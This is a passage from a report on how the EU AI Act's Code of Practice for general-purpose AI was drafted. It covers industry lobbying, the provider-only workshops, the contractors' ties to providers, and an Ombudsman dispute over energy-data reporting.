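The joint statement by the safety chairs is the fullest public comment from that group. They wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints", but they didn't name any. They still called it the best framework of its kind in the world, though this praise carries less weight because they were judging their own work.

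They were more specific about the AI Office, whose staff they called exceptional but too few and constantly occupied with urgent deadlines. As a result, they wrote, nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI and considering what they meant for the Office. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the British AI Security Institute does, with its own headhunters, higher pay and faster procedures. Two of the signatories had helped build that institute.

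The chairs could only recommend these changes. They also asked for regular reviews of the Code (for example, every two years), emergency updates in rare cases, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The two-year interval matches the AI Office's current plans.

Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on governance, spoke publicly during and after the drafting. In March 2025 she responded to the MEPs' protest by telling Fortune that the chairs looked forward to engaging with all stakeholders on the final version. That September she was a guest on The AI Policy Podcast, in the episode *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025). The episode covered how the Act and the Code came about for roughly twelve minutes, then how companies can use the Code and which systemic risks the Act addresses.

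Peukert mentions intense time pressure and online meetings across several time zones, often at short notice. He calls the four rounds of feedback a massive effort for everyone involved. He also thinks the speed did some harm, because hurried drafting can produce unclear rules and make it harder to say who is responsible for them.

### Who can claim credit

It is easiest to trace who was responsible for the text in the transparency and copyright chapters, which had two leaders each, while the safety chapter had nine. Measure 8.1 began in the part of the first draft assigned to Schaake's group, but this does not establish which of the group's three leaders wrote it or who proposed the separation of roles. The idea could equally have come from a participant's comment or a provider workshop.

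The chairs, the providers and the AI Office all influenced the content, and Peukert says none of them can claim the result as theirs alone. There was no formal vote to show who supported which rule. A chair can fairly claim to have led the drafting of a chapter. But to attribute a particular sentence to one person, outsiders would need evidence that the chairs cannot freely disclose before July 2030.

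## Criticism of the process and the replies

Campaign groups, authors' organisations, members of the European Parliament and the companies the Code would cover all criticised the drafting while it was under way. The most detailed account is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, researched with LobbyControl and published on 30 April 2025. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed participants, some of them anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU governments. The lobby papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted. The interviews are weaker evidence, because most of the people quoted were unhappy with the process and the chairs cannot freely give their own version before 2030.

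### Access to the chairs

The provider workshops attracted the most criticism. Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but only model providers could attend these separate meetings with the chairs, which excluded some 350 others, including rights groups, universities and smaller businesses. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen companies on the reported invitation list were American, nearly half of the total. Participants also said they never received the minutes, which the Commission had promised to share.

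These organisations met the chairs in online working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, a polling platform, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office usually took the ten most popular, though participants said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said the meetings had no chat function and listeners could respond to speakers only with emojis.

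The Commission described the process more favorably, saying that participants could speak and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline could fall before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, also had trouble finding allies. She asked for a list of the individual participants, did not get one, and wrote down the names she saw on the screen to look up later.

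Civil-society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained of the opposite imbalance, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Providers did make up fewer than one in ten of the organisations involved, but a seat in a crowded plenary was worth much less than a workshop with the drafters.

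The Commission denied the campaigners' charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with provider-only workshops the Commission itself had announced.

Peukert's defence is better because he accepts that providers had a special position and argues that it was justified. Under Article 56(3) of the Act, providers participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Providers are also the only companies that can sign the Code, and they know most about how the technology works. The chairs were free to meet any other stakeholder who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement may have been a compromise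 in which the Commission gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

This is a good argument for holding provider workshops, but it does not justify withholding the minutes, which would have let other participants see what the companies had asked for and respond. The offer of private meetings probably helped large organisations more than small ones, because many non-profits had only one or two people to follow the entire process.

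The workshops certainly took place, but the claim about the minutes relies on unnamed participants. The European Writers' Council supported the investigation in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), but its representatives were among the people interviewed, so its support adds little independent confirmation. Nemitz and Oueslati make a similar accusation about the end of the drafting, which cannot confirm the campaigners' account of the earlier workshops.

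### What changed between the second and third drafts

The campaigners argue that this access, together with lobbying, weakened the Code. Their clearest example is large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft, from December 2024, listed it among the "systemic risks" that providers of the most capable models would have to assess and mitigate, rather than the optional "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that it should be optional, and the third draft made it optional.

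| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of systemic risks | Among "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Copyright infringement through the model | Prohibition of infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

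The lobby papers show that two of the largest providers asked for the change before it happened. The identical wording suggests that they coordinated, or at least copied from a common source such as a trade association. But the papers cannot show why the chairs made the change.

There was also a legal argument for it. Under the third draft, a provider would need to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Both conditions echo the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the AI Office had reminded readers of the second draft that the Act already defined the term. Journalists have found biased software in European welfare offices that is much simpler than these models, so a drafter could have doubted that discrimination was a risk specific to the most capable ones.

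Eight people who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading in a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in March 2025. Five were sitting MEPs, two were former MEPs, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the EU governments as a Spanish minister. They argued that the draft confused the question of which models fall under the stricter rules, which depends partly on capabilities, with the question of which risks providers must then assess. Providers must assess all the systemic risks such a model may pose, they said, and the Act's definition expressly mentions fundamental rights. The signatories called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code of practice and urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

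The letter is strong evidence of what these negotiators intended, and they came from four political groups that often disagree. But it does not settle what the Act means. The definition refers to both high-impact capabilities and fundamental rights, and only the EU courts can decide authoritatively how the two relate.

Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models, walked out of the process. Other organisations stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them. One representative told the campaigners that staying would also help to legitimise the result.

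The final Code did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that signatories must always examine. The MEPs who had led work on the Act still generally welcomed the text in July. They mentioned intense lobbying and time pressure, but called the outcome "a compromise that retains core protections". By the end of July, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who had signed the March letter, was attacking the Code's rules on energy.

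Copyright was at least as contentious. An employee of a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft objected that the earlier drafts would reverse the burden of proof. The European Writers' Council wanted providers to disclose every copyrighted title they had used, so that authors could file complaints and check whether companies respected their opt-outs. The third draft moved towards the companies' position on several points, as the table shows. The phrase "reasonable efforts" still requires a company to act, but it makes a breach harder to prove.

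### The companies' case against the drafts

Civil-society groups complained that the chairs were leaving out parts of the Act, but the companies objected that they were adding to it. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft told governments that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Political pressure grew at the same time. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI, and Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and Bloomberg reported that the Mission also wanted to pause implementation of the Act. The letter became public only after the third draft, so it is better evidence of pressure on the final text than on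 the earlier concessions.

The companies were partly right. Article 55 is so brief that almost any concrete measure goes beyond its wording, and the Code was meant to supply such measures. Signing was voluntary, but an excessive measure could still have become the standard for judging companies that refused. Google and Microsoft eventually signed the whole Code, so they evidently found the final version acceptable. This fits the campaigners' account of successful lobbying, but the Commission also needed companies to accept the Code because it was voluntary.

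### The contractors' ties to providers

The AI Office hired a consortium to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers.

Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its AI assistant Copilot in French companies. Microsoft gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the Code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and in return can join task forces on EU policy and contribute to the think tank's research priorities.

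The evidence for these ties is strong, since much of it comes from the companies' own announcements. It is unclear whether the ties affected the Code, or how. Insiders said that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. A slanted summary could have greatly influenced the chairs, who had little time to read hundreds of submissions, but the campaigners give no example of one.

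EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could compromise its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the campaigners that business ties are not automatically such a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion. He still considered the arrangement politically problematic and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to say which tasks the consortium performed, and the other two contractors did not respond. The two groups told Table.Media that the Commission had not answered follow-up questions (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

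In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. They had some reason for optimism, because in a 2020 case the Ombudsman had warned against awarding policy-related contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

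There is little public record of what happened to the complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* mentions no inquiry into the contractors in its pages on integrity and on contracts. In 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho named three open inquiries on AI, none of them about the consortium, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Her office does not investigate every complaint, and it handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024. The complaint may therefore have ended without an inquiry, but that would not mean the Ombudswoman had cleared the contractors.

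The chairs' own independence is a separate matter. In their report, the campaigners accused none of the chairs of a conflict of interest.

### The exemption on energy data

One complaint about the final text concerned energy reporting. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume. The Code's documentation form covers the energy used to train a model and, where applicable, to run it. But according to the Green Software Foundation, a provider may leave this out if it lacks "critical information" from the company that supplies its computing power or hardware.

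On 29 July, Lagodinsky called the exemption a loophole that violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). Three days later, the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption made the Act's transparency obligations unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

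The Commission said it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, Anjinho asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and to clarify why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested. She opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In July the EU legislators abolished the procedure for general validity, so her last question no longer mattered in practice.

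Anjinho has since closed the inquiry. In October 2026 she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to act, so a change to the exemption will probably have to wait for the Code's first review.

### Speed and accountability

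The energy dispute is an example of a problem Peukert sees in the whole process. No single party controlled the drafting, signing and approval of the Code, and Peukert concludes that accountability remains unclear.

People who objected to the content usually turned to the Commission. The MEPs and the European Writers' Council wrote to Virkkunen, and Lagodinsky asked the Commission to correct the text. But on energy, the Commission replied that it could not change a single provision. The chairs could have made such a change until their work ended in July 2025. After that, a critic with a well-founded objection to a sentence could find nobody who accepted both that they were responsible for it and that they could correct it.

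Peukert does not consider the Code illegitimate. It had relatively broad support, and he regards the positive assessments by the Commission and the Board as its strongest claim to legitimacy. But he also writes that the two bodies "rubber-stamped" a text the main parties had already settled. If so, the assessments were less of an independent check than the formal procedure suggests.

Peukert's warning that haste can produce "low-quality law" matches the European Writers' Council's complaint to Virkkunen, during the drafting, about a "rushed procedure". His criticism is more persuasive than his defence of the provider workshops, because here he is questioning a process he helped to lead. But the warning is general, and he does not compare the Code with one drafted over a longer period. The official guidance on Measure 8.1 does not prove that haste harmed the Code, since carefully drafted rules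 can need clarification too.

A slower process would not necessarily be more open, since harmonised standards have prompted similar complaints. Another of Anjinho's inquiries concerns the European bodies writing AI standards for the Commission. The civil-society organisation that complained objected that these bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards, do not publish minutes of their meetings, and give some interests too much weight.
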